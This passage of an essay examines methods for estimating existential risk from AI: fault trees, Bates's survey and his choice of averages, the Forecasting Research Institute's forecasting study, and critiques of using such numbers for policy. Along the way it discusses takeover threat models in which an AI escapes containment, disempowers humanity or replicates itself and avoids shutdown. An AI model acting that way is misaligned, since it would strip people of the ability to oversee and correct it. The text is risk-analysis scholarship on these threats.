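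His second objection is to what he calls linear models, in which each layer of protection works independently of the others. In one of his scenarios, an early disaster leads governments to attempt a ban, and funding for AI research dries up. Powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people understand it less well than they would have if research had continued. The attempted ban therefore makes oversight harder. To use invented figures, suppose an attempt raises the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 60% but lowers the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 35%. The risk becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.65, or 6.5%, slightly higher than the 6.25% without the attempt.

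Grossi's third objection is that nobody knows how many ways of surviving the list has missed. Adding one more with an even chance of success halves the risk to about 3.1%, and adding four lowers it to 0.4%, so longer lists lower the answer in this model too. He concludes that there may be no sensible number or range for the total. This uncertainty matters less for ranking interventions. If the choice between a ban and alignment research doesn't affect the missing ways of surviving, they scale the risk by the same factor under either choice. But Grossi warns that they might have unforeseeable interactions with the known ones.

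### A fault tree for choosing interventions

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a fault tree to look for measures that would reduce the risk. They consider an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans, a process they call takeoff. Six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
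- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree then divides some of these conditions into more detailed events and links five interventions to the events they could influence. Boards that review risky research could stop a dangerous project or require it to use containment. Safety research could prevent mistakes in designing the AI's goals. Restrictions built into an AI and other AI systems that police it could keep a superintelligence from escaping. Enhancing human abilities could help people keep up with AI.

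Barrett and Baum's tree shows when some of these measures would work. Enhanced humans might keep control during a slow takeoff but would have no time to act during a fast one, so whether to fund human enhancement depends first on how fast takeoff would be. The tree cannot rank the five interventions, because Barrett and Baum consider many of the quantities highly uncertain and give no probabilities. It also covers only superintelligence that arises when an AI repeatedly improves itself, which plays a much smaller part in Carlsmith's argument.

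Barrett and Baum are unusually open about their doubts over the tree's structure. One part separates safety measures that designers build in before launch from those that people take during takeoff. Barrett and Baum do not know whether either set alone would be enough (an AND gate, since both would have to fail) or whether both are necessary (an OR gate), so they label the gate "AND/OR?".

The choice of gate can reverse a ranking. Suppose that measures before launch have an 80% chance of working and measures during takeoff a 20% chance, that the two are independent, and that the same budget could raise either figure by 10 points. (These numbers are invented.)

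| | Chance that safety fails if either set is enough (AND) | Chance that safety fails if both are necessary (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 16% | 84% |
| Improve measures before launch to 90% | 8% | 82% |
| Improve measures during takeoff to 30% | 14% | 76% |

If either set of measures is enough on its own, funding should go to the more reliable set, but if both are necessary, it should go to the less reliable one. Soares and Carlsmith disagree about much the same thing, since Soares lists what must go right to avoid catastrophe, while Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for one to happen.

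An analyst who thought the two gates equally likely would have no reason to prefer either improvement, since each leaves an average failure chance of 45%. More precise values for the 80% and 20% would not change this, because when the gates are equally likely, cutting either probability by 10 points always lowers the average by 5 points. If she could learn which gate was right before spending the money, she could choose the better improvement for that gate, which would lower the average by another 3 percentage points, to 42%.

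## Bates's recalculation and the search for the step that matters most

Carlsmith and his reviewers mostly gave a single figure for each step, though few of them would claim to know those figures exactly. Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that ignoring this uncertainty leads people to overestimate the danger. Multiplying the average answers in his survey gave a risk of 18.7%, but allowing for how much the answers varied gave 1.6%. He also used the variation to work out which step researchers should study first.

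Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund was offering prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. It put the chance of catastrophe at 15% once artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities in every area, is invented, and it treated a move to 7% or 35% as a major change. Judges of an earlier contest had told Bates that he had not shown why formal uncertainty analysis matters in fields with little measurement, and he meant this essay as a worked example.

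### A method from the search for alien life

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why we see no sign of aliens. The galaxy has so many stars that it should contain many civilisations even if each star has only a small chance of producing one. Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.

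Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, attribute the paradox to using a single best guess for each factor. In their simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at any one star, and each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. With 100 billion stars, that gives 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, because a few very crowded galaxies offset the many empty or nearly empty ones.

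They then applied the idea to published estimates. For each of the seven factors in the Drake equation, they picked one estimate at random. They multiplied the seven together and repeated the process many times. The mean result was 53 million civilisations, but about 30% of the results were below one. Someone who takes the published estimates seriously should therefore not be very surprised to find the galaxy empty.

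Bates borrows an illustration from Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018). Suppose God flipped a coin and made 10 billion alien civilisations if it landed heads and none if it landed tails. The average is 5 billion, but seeing none isn't a paradox because it only means the coin landed tails.

### The survey and the 5,000 draws

Bates collected answers from 42 readers of websites where AI risk is a common topic, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's six premises to the Future Fund's question, so his chain assumes that AGI exists and sets no deadline for the catastrophe. He also added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe.

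| Step, given the steps before it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
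| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer when asked for the total directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

He then copied the method of Sandberg and colleagues. A spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more. The 1.6% is an average of all 5,000 products.

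*'Dissolving' AI Risk* explains the skew by pointing out that a high answer cannot make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% would not raise the total. With more steps, at least one of the answers picked is more likely to be very low.

### Where the fall comes from

The skew is real, but it can't explain a fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. When the picks are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means:

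E[p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[p₆]

More variation at a step makes very low and very high totals more common without changing this average, just as the expected number of civilisations stayed at 100.

Bates instead averages estimates by taking the geometric mean of odds. This means converting each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds of all n estimates together, taking the nth root and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives more weight to estimates close to 0 or 1 than the ordinary mean does. For example, it gives 1% for estimates of 50%, 1% and 0.01%, and 99% for estimates of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, while the ordinary means are 17% and 83%.

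Answers about single steps tended to be high, so this kind of average pulled them up before Bates multiplied them to get 18.7%. Products of six answers tended to be low, so the same kind of average pulled them down to 1.6%. Commenters on the essay asked for the other combinations, and Bates supplied them:

| Method | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
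| Multiply answers picked from different respondents, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each respondent's own six answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The first two rows in the column of ordinary means nearly match, as the formula requires. Random sampling and a few missing answers would account for the small gap. So allowing for uncertainty hardly changed the ordinary mean, and the nearly twelvefold fall came from the choice of average.

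The last row also casts doubt on the essay's view that the respondents were consistent. Bates thought so because the 23.2% they gave directly was close to the 18.7% from multiplying the average steps. But the 23.2% is a geometric mean of odds across respondents, and multiplying each respondent's own six answers before averaging in the same way gives 2.3%, a tenth as much. Missing answers may explain part of this gap, but it is in the same direction as the gap between the superforecasters' total and the product of their steps, and it is larger.

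### Which average should guide a decision

One commenter argued for the ordinary mean with a bet on two coins. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that does so 98% of the time. The bettor wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise. Her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, so overall it is the ordinary mean, 25%, and the bet earns her $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If she used that figure, she would expect to lose $11 and turn down a good bet.

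Bates's own results lead to the same conclusion. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of 50% or more, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total risk, so the overall probability cannot be 1.6%.

The comparison with aliens fails here. Fermi's puzzle is about how surprising it is to see no civilisations at all, and the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to that, whereas the Future Fund was asking for the probability of a single event. As another commenter put it, if God flips a coin to decide whether the risk is 3% or 33%, then the risk is 18%, and the average is not misleading.

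The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when an analyst is pooling the opinions of several forecasters. Jaime Sevilla, whom one commenter quoted, recommends it as the default because it beat the ordinary mean and the median in two large comparisons of forecasts. But he recommends the ordinary mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Bates treats his draws as possible worlds, only one of which can be ours, and on that reading the ordinary mean is the right choice. If the draws are opinions, they are strange to pool, since each combines the answers of up to six people and may not match anyone's view.

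The commenter who proposed the bet suggested using both averages. An analyst would pool people's answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, describe her remaining uncertainty as a distribution, and act on that distribution's ordinary mean. That seems sensible, though she must still decide how much uncertainty remains after the pooling.

Bates replied that either average was defensible and that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds. He wanted readers to look at the whole distribution, especially the half of the draws below 3%. But the prize money depended on the average, because 1.6% would have been a major change for the Future Fund and 9.65% would not.

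### What happens when respondents are mixed

The whole distribution is also problematic because it depends on treating each person's six answers as unrelated. Suppose there are only two respondents, one who answers 90% at every step and one who answers 30%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of 53% and 0.07%, with a mean of 27%. If the spreadsheet instead picks each answer at random from either respondent, the average answer at every step is 60%, and the mean total falls to 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

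| | Respondents kept separate | Answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | 27% | 4.7% |
| Share of totals below 3% | 50% | 66% |
| Share of totals at 50% or more | 50% | 2% |

Mixing nearly eliminates the high-risk worlds, because a draw reaches 53% only if all six picks come from the pessimist. It also makes the result depend on the number of questions. If Bates had asked these two people one question about the total, he would have recorded a mean of 27%. Splitting a step in two doesn't change the total for a person who answers consistently, but it lowers the mean of the mixed totals whenever the same people are pessimistic about both halves.

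Bates called this the strongest argument against his method. He checked the correlations between answers and found more than chance would produce, though most involved the step about how hard safe systems are to build. He also merged some steps to make a four-step chain, which produced fewer very low totals but hardly changed the geometric mean of odds. From the last two rows of the earlier table, he concluded that mixing might have lowered his result by about half, which he thought tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more.

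The problem is worse for anyone who uses the ordinary mean. Keeping each person's answers together raises it from 9.65% to 17.3%, above the Future Fund's 15%. The same 42 questionnaires can therefore support a claim that the fund's estimate was far too high or slightly too low.

Whether to mix the answers depends on why each respondent's answers are correlated. A gloomy temperament might push all six of someone's answers up, and mixing would then help to cancel the error. But a respondent might also have a good reason for pessimism that applies to several steps, for instance that AI will advance too fast for anyone to test or contain it. Mixing would then remove a correlation that should be kept. Bates's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

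A few extreme answers also have a large effect. When a commenter asked what would happen without them, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers at each step, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. After this trimming, only the answers about whether an AI could disempower humanity still varied by a factor of ten or more. Bates acknowledged that he had overlooked this limitation.

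Disagreement among people is also different from uncertainty about the world. One respondent might be sure that survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, while another might think safety is equally likely to turn out very easy (a 1% risk) or very hard (a 99% risk). Both would answer 50%, so the survey wouldn't show that the second respondent considers two very different worlds possible. Some respondents told Bates that they held two-peaked views of this kind, but his form gave them no way to enter them. His finding that about half the draws fall below 3% describes combinations of answers, so it doesn't imply that we have an even chance of living in a low-risk world.

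### Which step separates safe worlds from dangerous ones

Bates recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, and less on estimating the average risk. To see which step would be most informative, he labelled draws below 3% "safe" and draws above 35% "dangerous", and compared the answers that produced each group.

A step separates the two groups well if its answers differ a lot between them. The step about incentives separates them poorly, because nearly everyone gave a high figure and the groups look alike. The step about building safe systems separates them better, because a low figure there, such as 20%, appears in many safe draws and almost no dangerous ones.

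*'Dissolving' AI Risk* identifies two questions as the most informative. One is whether the chance that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task is below about 60%. The other is whether the chance that an AI could go on to disempower humanity is below about 50%. Bates sets the first aside because a low figure means that somebody probably does use AI to kill most of humanity. The remaining question is about containment, or people's ability to stop an AI that is trying to take over.

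The label "safe" covers only the risk from AI that escapes control, so some worlds labelled safe are still dangerous. A draw can fall below 3% because deliberate misuse is very likely, and in such a world humanity is in great danger from AI that remains under someone's control.

The published summary identifies containment as the best early test of which world we live in, but the conclusion identifies the best test as whether alignment turns out to be easy. The conclusion's choice is probably left over from an earlier version, since what appears to be an earlier draft has alignment in both places. The analysis favours containment in both versions.

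Even so, the slip shows how little separates containment from alignment as the step that matters most. Bates ranked the steps by comparing the shapes of curves, which he warns are "horrifically easy to misinterpret" by eye, and he gives no score for how far containment is ahead. A funder choosing between research on containment and research on alignment would need that score, and would need to know whether it would hold if the analysis kept each respondent's answers together.

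Comparing the experts with the full group gives some support to the case for containment. Their average answers are close at most steps, but on whether an AI could disempower humanity, the experts average 75.9% and the full group 57.0%. Bates attributes almost all of the difference between the two totals to this step, but the table suggests a smaller share. Putting the experts' figure for this step into the full group's chain raises the total from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over halfway to the experts' 29.6%. The step is still the largest single source of the gap, though with only 14 experts, this could easily be due to chance.

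Bates goes further, saying that if we could contain a hostile AI with a probability of at least about 60%, we would very likely be in a safe world. His survey averages don't support this. With containment at 60% and the other five steps at their averages, the risk is 13%. Containment would have to work about 91% of the time to bring the risk down to 3%. Most of the safe draws presumably had a low answer at some other step as well, so a high chance of containment would often not be enough by itself to make the world safe.

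### Separating worlds and choosing between actions

The steps that best distinguish high-risk worlds from low-risk ones are those whose estimates vary most in proportion to their size, so Bates's ranking is close to a ranking by share of variance. Because the same proportional cut to any step in a chain reduces the total risk equally, the ranking gives no reason to spend money on containment itself. It ranks only research questions, and it does so without considering what anyone would do with the answers.

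In an invented case, the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and a perfect study of containment would reveal which. A funder can pay for a programme that halves the risk, which would avert 0.5 or 9.5 percentage points, or 5 on average. She could instead spend the money on another project, which averts the same amount of risk whichever figure is correct.

| | Cheap programme | Expensive programme |
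|---|---|---|
| Risk averted if she spends the money elsewhere | 0.2 points | 2.5 points |
| Best choice without the study | Programme (5 points on average) | Programme (5 points on average) |
| Best choice if the risk is 1% | Programme (0.5 points) | Elsewhere (2.5 points) |
| Best choice if the risk is 19% | Programme (9.5 points) | Programme (9.5 points) |
| Average with the study | 5 points | 6 points |
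| Value of the study | 0 | 1 point |

The study distinguishes between the worlds equally well in both columns, but it has value only when the programme is so expensive that running it would be a mistake in the low-risk world.

Bates makes two claims without saying how they fit together. He tells individuals that it hardly matters whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%, because many cheap measures are worth taking at any of those levels. He tells funders that learning which world we live in could save trillions of dollars in unnecessary protection. The first claim is true of cheap measures, and the second could be true of very expensive ones, such as giving up many of AI's economic benefits. A small funder choosing among cheap projects may therefore have little use for the research he recommends, while a government considering a long halt to AI development might gain a lot from it.

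The value also depends on whether anyone can learn the answer in time. A commenter pointed out that an analyst can divide a 10% risk into possible worlds in many ways, such as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one in ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. All three average 10%, so the arithmetic is no reason to prefer any of them. The division is useful only if it is based on something that research could discover before the decision and that the decision would not change. How hard it is to contain a hostile AI may be partly a fact of this kind, but it also depends on how much governments and companies spend on containment, which is one of the things a funder is trying to decide.

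### Changing the order of events

Some commenters thought the chain itself was the main problem. One predicted that applying the same survey method to a list of things that must go right for humanity to survive would produce a much higher but equally unreliable estimate of the risk. Bates agreed that uncertainty about the model's structure needed separate treatment, and wrote a second essay about it for a later contest run by Open Philanthropy.

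Carlsmith's chain covers whether each step happens by 2070, but not when, or whether people might solve the alignment problem before the catastrophe. Bates rebuilt the model as a race between three outcomes. In the first, AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. In the second, researchers find a way to make AI completely safe. In the third, some other disaster comes first, such as a pandemic, a world dictatorship or the deliberate misuse of AI.

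His survey had also asked for dates, and the median respondent expected a catastrophe in the mid-2050s, if one happened, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that used only these medians, the solution would always arrive a few years too late. Bates instead drew dates at random from the survey answers thousands of times and recorded which outcome came first. He held the probability of each step at its mean, so that any change in the result would come from the new structure.

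The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. Both figures are probabilities of an outcome, so the size of this fall doesn't depend on a choice of average, unlike the fall in the first essay. Total existential risk fell by less than a third, because another disaster happens instead in many of the runs where AI no longer comes first.

Mixing respondents may have affected this result too. Only about 20% of them put alignment strictly before catastrophe. Since Bates drew the dates separately, a run could combine one person's early date for alignment with another's late date for catastrophe. Alignment would then come first more often than respondents expected. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that ends the danger for good. Bates says he is no expert on this point and lists it among the places where Carlsmith's simpler model is safer to use.

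The new structure does let a funder estimate the effect of delaying AGI, which has no parameter in Carlsmith's chain. When Bates moved the invention of AGI from 2024 to 2070, the risk from out-of-control AI roughly halved, because researchers had longer to solve alignment. He calculates from this that each year of delay raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.1 percentage points, but doubts that the model is sophisticated enough to support that figure. The model assumes that progress on alignment depends on time. If it depends instead on money, or on experiments with the most advanced systems, a delay that also held those back would achieve less.

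## Forecasters who disagree about AI, and the questions that would move them

Bates's survey recorded how much people's answers about AI differed, but not what evidence would change them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute put that question to 22 people on opposing sides, whose typical estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 250. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the exercise an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under neutral moderators, learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

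### Two groups and eight weeks of argument

In a larger tournament in 2022, the institute found that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither side persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments, or that nobody had made the case for concern well enough. The institute designed the new study partly to test these explanations.

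The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had given estimates below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the institute expected them to answer above 10%. It began recruiting them from names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's position.

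The forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world's yearly output below $1 trillion for a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a future in which AI permanently controls a large and productive population.

| | Concerned | Sceptics |
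|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to about 20, and the ratio between them fell from 250 to 167. Debate explains little of this change. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, three of them citing how governments and the public had responded to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell.

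Each group could list most of the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out one of the concerned group's arguments, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made the same argument against Carlsmith.

The two groups agreed about more than their totals suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking required in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very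 low wellbeing. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group's median probability for these outcomes was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Before 2100, the medians were 35% and 7.6%.

So part of the disagreement is about timing, and another part, smaller than it looks, is about how hard it would be to kill everyone. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group still said 32% and the sceptics 1%.

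### Scoring a question

The institute looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible questions. Participants then made forecasts on 33 of the most promising, taking ten minutes for each, and spent about an hour on each of four.

For each question, a participant gave the chance that the answer would be yes, P(C), and an estimate of the risk if it was, P(U | C). The researchers worked out the estimate for a no, because a consistent forecaster's current estimate must be the weighted average of the two:

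P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk at 30%. One question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their own estimates had halved. Riley gave this a 20% chance and would lower the 30% estimate to 15% if it happened. Riley's estimate would therefore rise to about 33.8% if it didn't, since 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 33.8% ≈ 30%.

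To score the expected change of mind, the study uses a logarithmic measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This measure is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Riley's uncertainty is 0.2653 now. It would be 0.1836 after a yes and 0.2777 after a no, for an average of 0.2589 weighted by the chance of each answer. Learning the answer should reduce Riley's uncertainty by 0.0064 on average, or 2.4%.

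That represents a one in five chance that Riley's estimate will halve, so it is less trivial than it sounds. A question would score 100% only if its answer revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. The logarithmic scale also gives weight to small probabilities, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%.

The institute calls this score the value of information, but uses the term differently from the first section. The score measures how far an answer would move a belief, whether or not any decision would change. In that respect it is closer to a variance share.

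### Why the gap closes so slowly

A question that would change one person's forecast may not narrow a disagreement between two people, so the study has a separate score for that. The highest-scoring question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. METR, then called ARC Evals, is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

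The study works through one typical pair, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers pool the two forecasts of a yes using the geometric mean of odds, which gives 22.2%. Weighting the gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, a fall of 1 point, or 4.6%. Rosenberg and colleagues report a fall of 1.22 points, or 5.35%. The 5.35% figure is correct for their logarithmic measure of disagreement, but they seem to have applied it to the gap in points.

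Even this small fall depends on whose forecast of the answer is used. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if the chance of a yes is Yael's 31.5%, and falls to 20.9 if it is Blake's 15%. This follows from the rule in the first section that nobody can expect evidence to raise or lower her own estimate on average. If Blake and Yael agreed on the chance of a yes, and Yael's estimate stayed higher whatever the answer, the expected gap in points would not narrow.

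A good question for closing the gap between two forecasters is therefore one whose answer they predict differently but would interpret the same way. The study gives an invented example in which Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't, but Alice thinks the chance of such growth is 1% and Bob thinks it is 44%. Finding out whether the growth happened would remove nearly all of their disagreement.

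The real participants rarely agreed about what an answer would mean. After a yes on the METR question, the median sceptic would rise to 1%, ten times the starting figure, while the median concerned participant would be at 25%. After a no, the median sceptic would be at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at about 23%. Most of the expected convergence comes from the concerned group lowering their estimates after a no, because the sceptics think a yes is very unlikely. Even so, this was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting its quick and longer versions together.

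### Different questions for different people

The table gives each group's median answers for six of the questions. The last two columns show how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove.

| Would this happen by 2030? | Chance of a yes (concerned / sceptics) | Risk after a yes (concerned / sceptics) | Uncertainty removed, concerned | Uncertainty removed, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
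| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year or more | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 0% | 0.45% |
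| US growth has averaged 4% a year since 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

Each group would learn most if people who share its views changed their minds. The participants probably assumed that their peers would do so only for a good reason, and weren't planning just to copy them. The sceptics didn't trust alignment researchers in the same way, so the question about them would probably widen the gap between the groups. If the answer is no, which is more likely, Riley's estimate would rise and the median sceptic's would not change.

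The scores are higher when each person can choose a different question. The median participant's best question would remove 5.3% of their uncertainty in the concerned group and 9.5% in the sceptical group. For someone who puts the risk at 25%, a question in this range might have a 20% chance of lowering their estimate to about 6%.

The sceptics' low starting estimates also limit how far they can expect any evidence to move them. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it above 1%. The study did not cover how people would respond to several surprises together, which might move them further than any single answer.

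A question about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 removed 8.9% of the median concerned participant's uncertainty, the highest score for either group. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower risk, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that dangerous AI was close, and others as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

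In a related project, the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find better questions and build conditional trees, in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it. The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then gave the conditional forecasts needed to score them. Among questions due to be answered in 2030, the average one from the interviews was nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

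This suggests that forecasters spend a lot of effort on questions that matter little for the long-term risk. But popular questions are a low standard for comparison, and only superforecasters scored the 75 questions. A worried alignment researcher might have ranked them quite differently.

### What a conditional forecast leaves out

These forecasts are not necessarily a guide to policy. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 9% if countries enforced an international pause in AI research for at least six months by 2030, compared with about 22% otherwise. That difference doesn't necessarily mean that a pause would more than halve the risk.

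Most participants seem to have considered everything an event would reveal about the world, so their conditional forecasts don't isolate the event's own effect on the risk. Governments that agreed to a pause, for example, would probably also be cooperating well and taking the danger seriously in other ways. The evidence can also point the opposite way from the effect. New regulations might reduce the risk while showing that AI had become alarming enough to make governments pass them. To estimate a measure's leverage, an analyst would have to ask a separate question about what would happen if someone introduced the measure and nothing else were different.

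It is also unclear whether people can predict how they will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their risk estimates, but several lowered their estimates during the study because policymakers were paying more attention. In their ten-minute forecasts, their median estimate of the risk was 37% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The prospect of these disasters raised the median estimate in the quick forecasts but lowered it after longer thought, presumably because such disasters might provoke a strong response.

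Most of the questions run until 2030. Until then, the scores reflect what participants in 2023 expected to learn. Only their later behaviour can show whether they would respond as they predicted.

### The case against using the numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. They start from what a government owes to people harmed by its decisions. If it restricts the open release of AI models, it must be able to justify the restriction to the companies and users who lose out. A probability has no authority of its own, so the forecaster has to justify it.

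An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, but there is no similar set of cases for extinction caused by AI. Comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution are little help in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but no such theory covers technical progress and government.

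That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". People often trust forecasters who have a good record on other questions, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and a record is nearly useless for checking estimates of very rare events.

Suppose two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% to an event with a one in a million chance. It would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would have the better score under the logarithmic scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. The numbers are this large because the two forecasters differ on only 1% of the questions, and by very little on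 each.

The penalties also push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while someone who exaggerates a tiny risk loses almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that this belief makes a serious chance of disaster easier to believe in. People who think the risk is high may also be more inclined to take up forecasting. Averaging many forecasts would not remove a bias that most forecasters share.

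The scoring argument is stronger against low estimates than high ones. A good record could not establish whether a sceptic's 0.1% should really be one in a million, but a forecaster who never went below 25% on any subject would start to look worse within hundreds or thousands of questions. The case against the concerned group's figures therefore depends mainly on the lack of comparable events. Without them, a forecaster could be accurate about everything else and still greatly overestimate the risk from AI.

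Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument undermines a claim that the risk is negligible as much as a claim that it is 10%.

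### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants to describe AI risk with more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Lohn argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance, and that most of the uncertainty about AI comes from ignorance.

His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three. How likely are you to roll a star?

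- You know of one star among six sides, so the evidence for a star supports a figure of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this belief.
- Two sides are certainly blank and any of the other four could show a star, so a star has a plausibility of 4/6, or 67%.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so you might estimate the probability at 1/3, or 33%.

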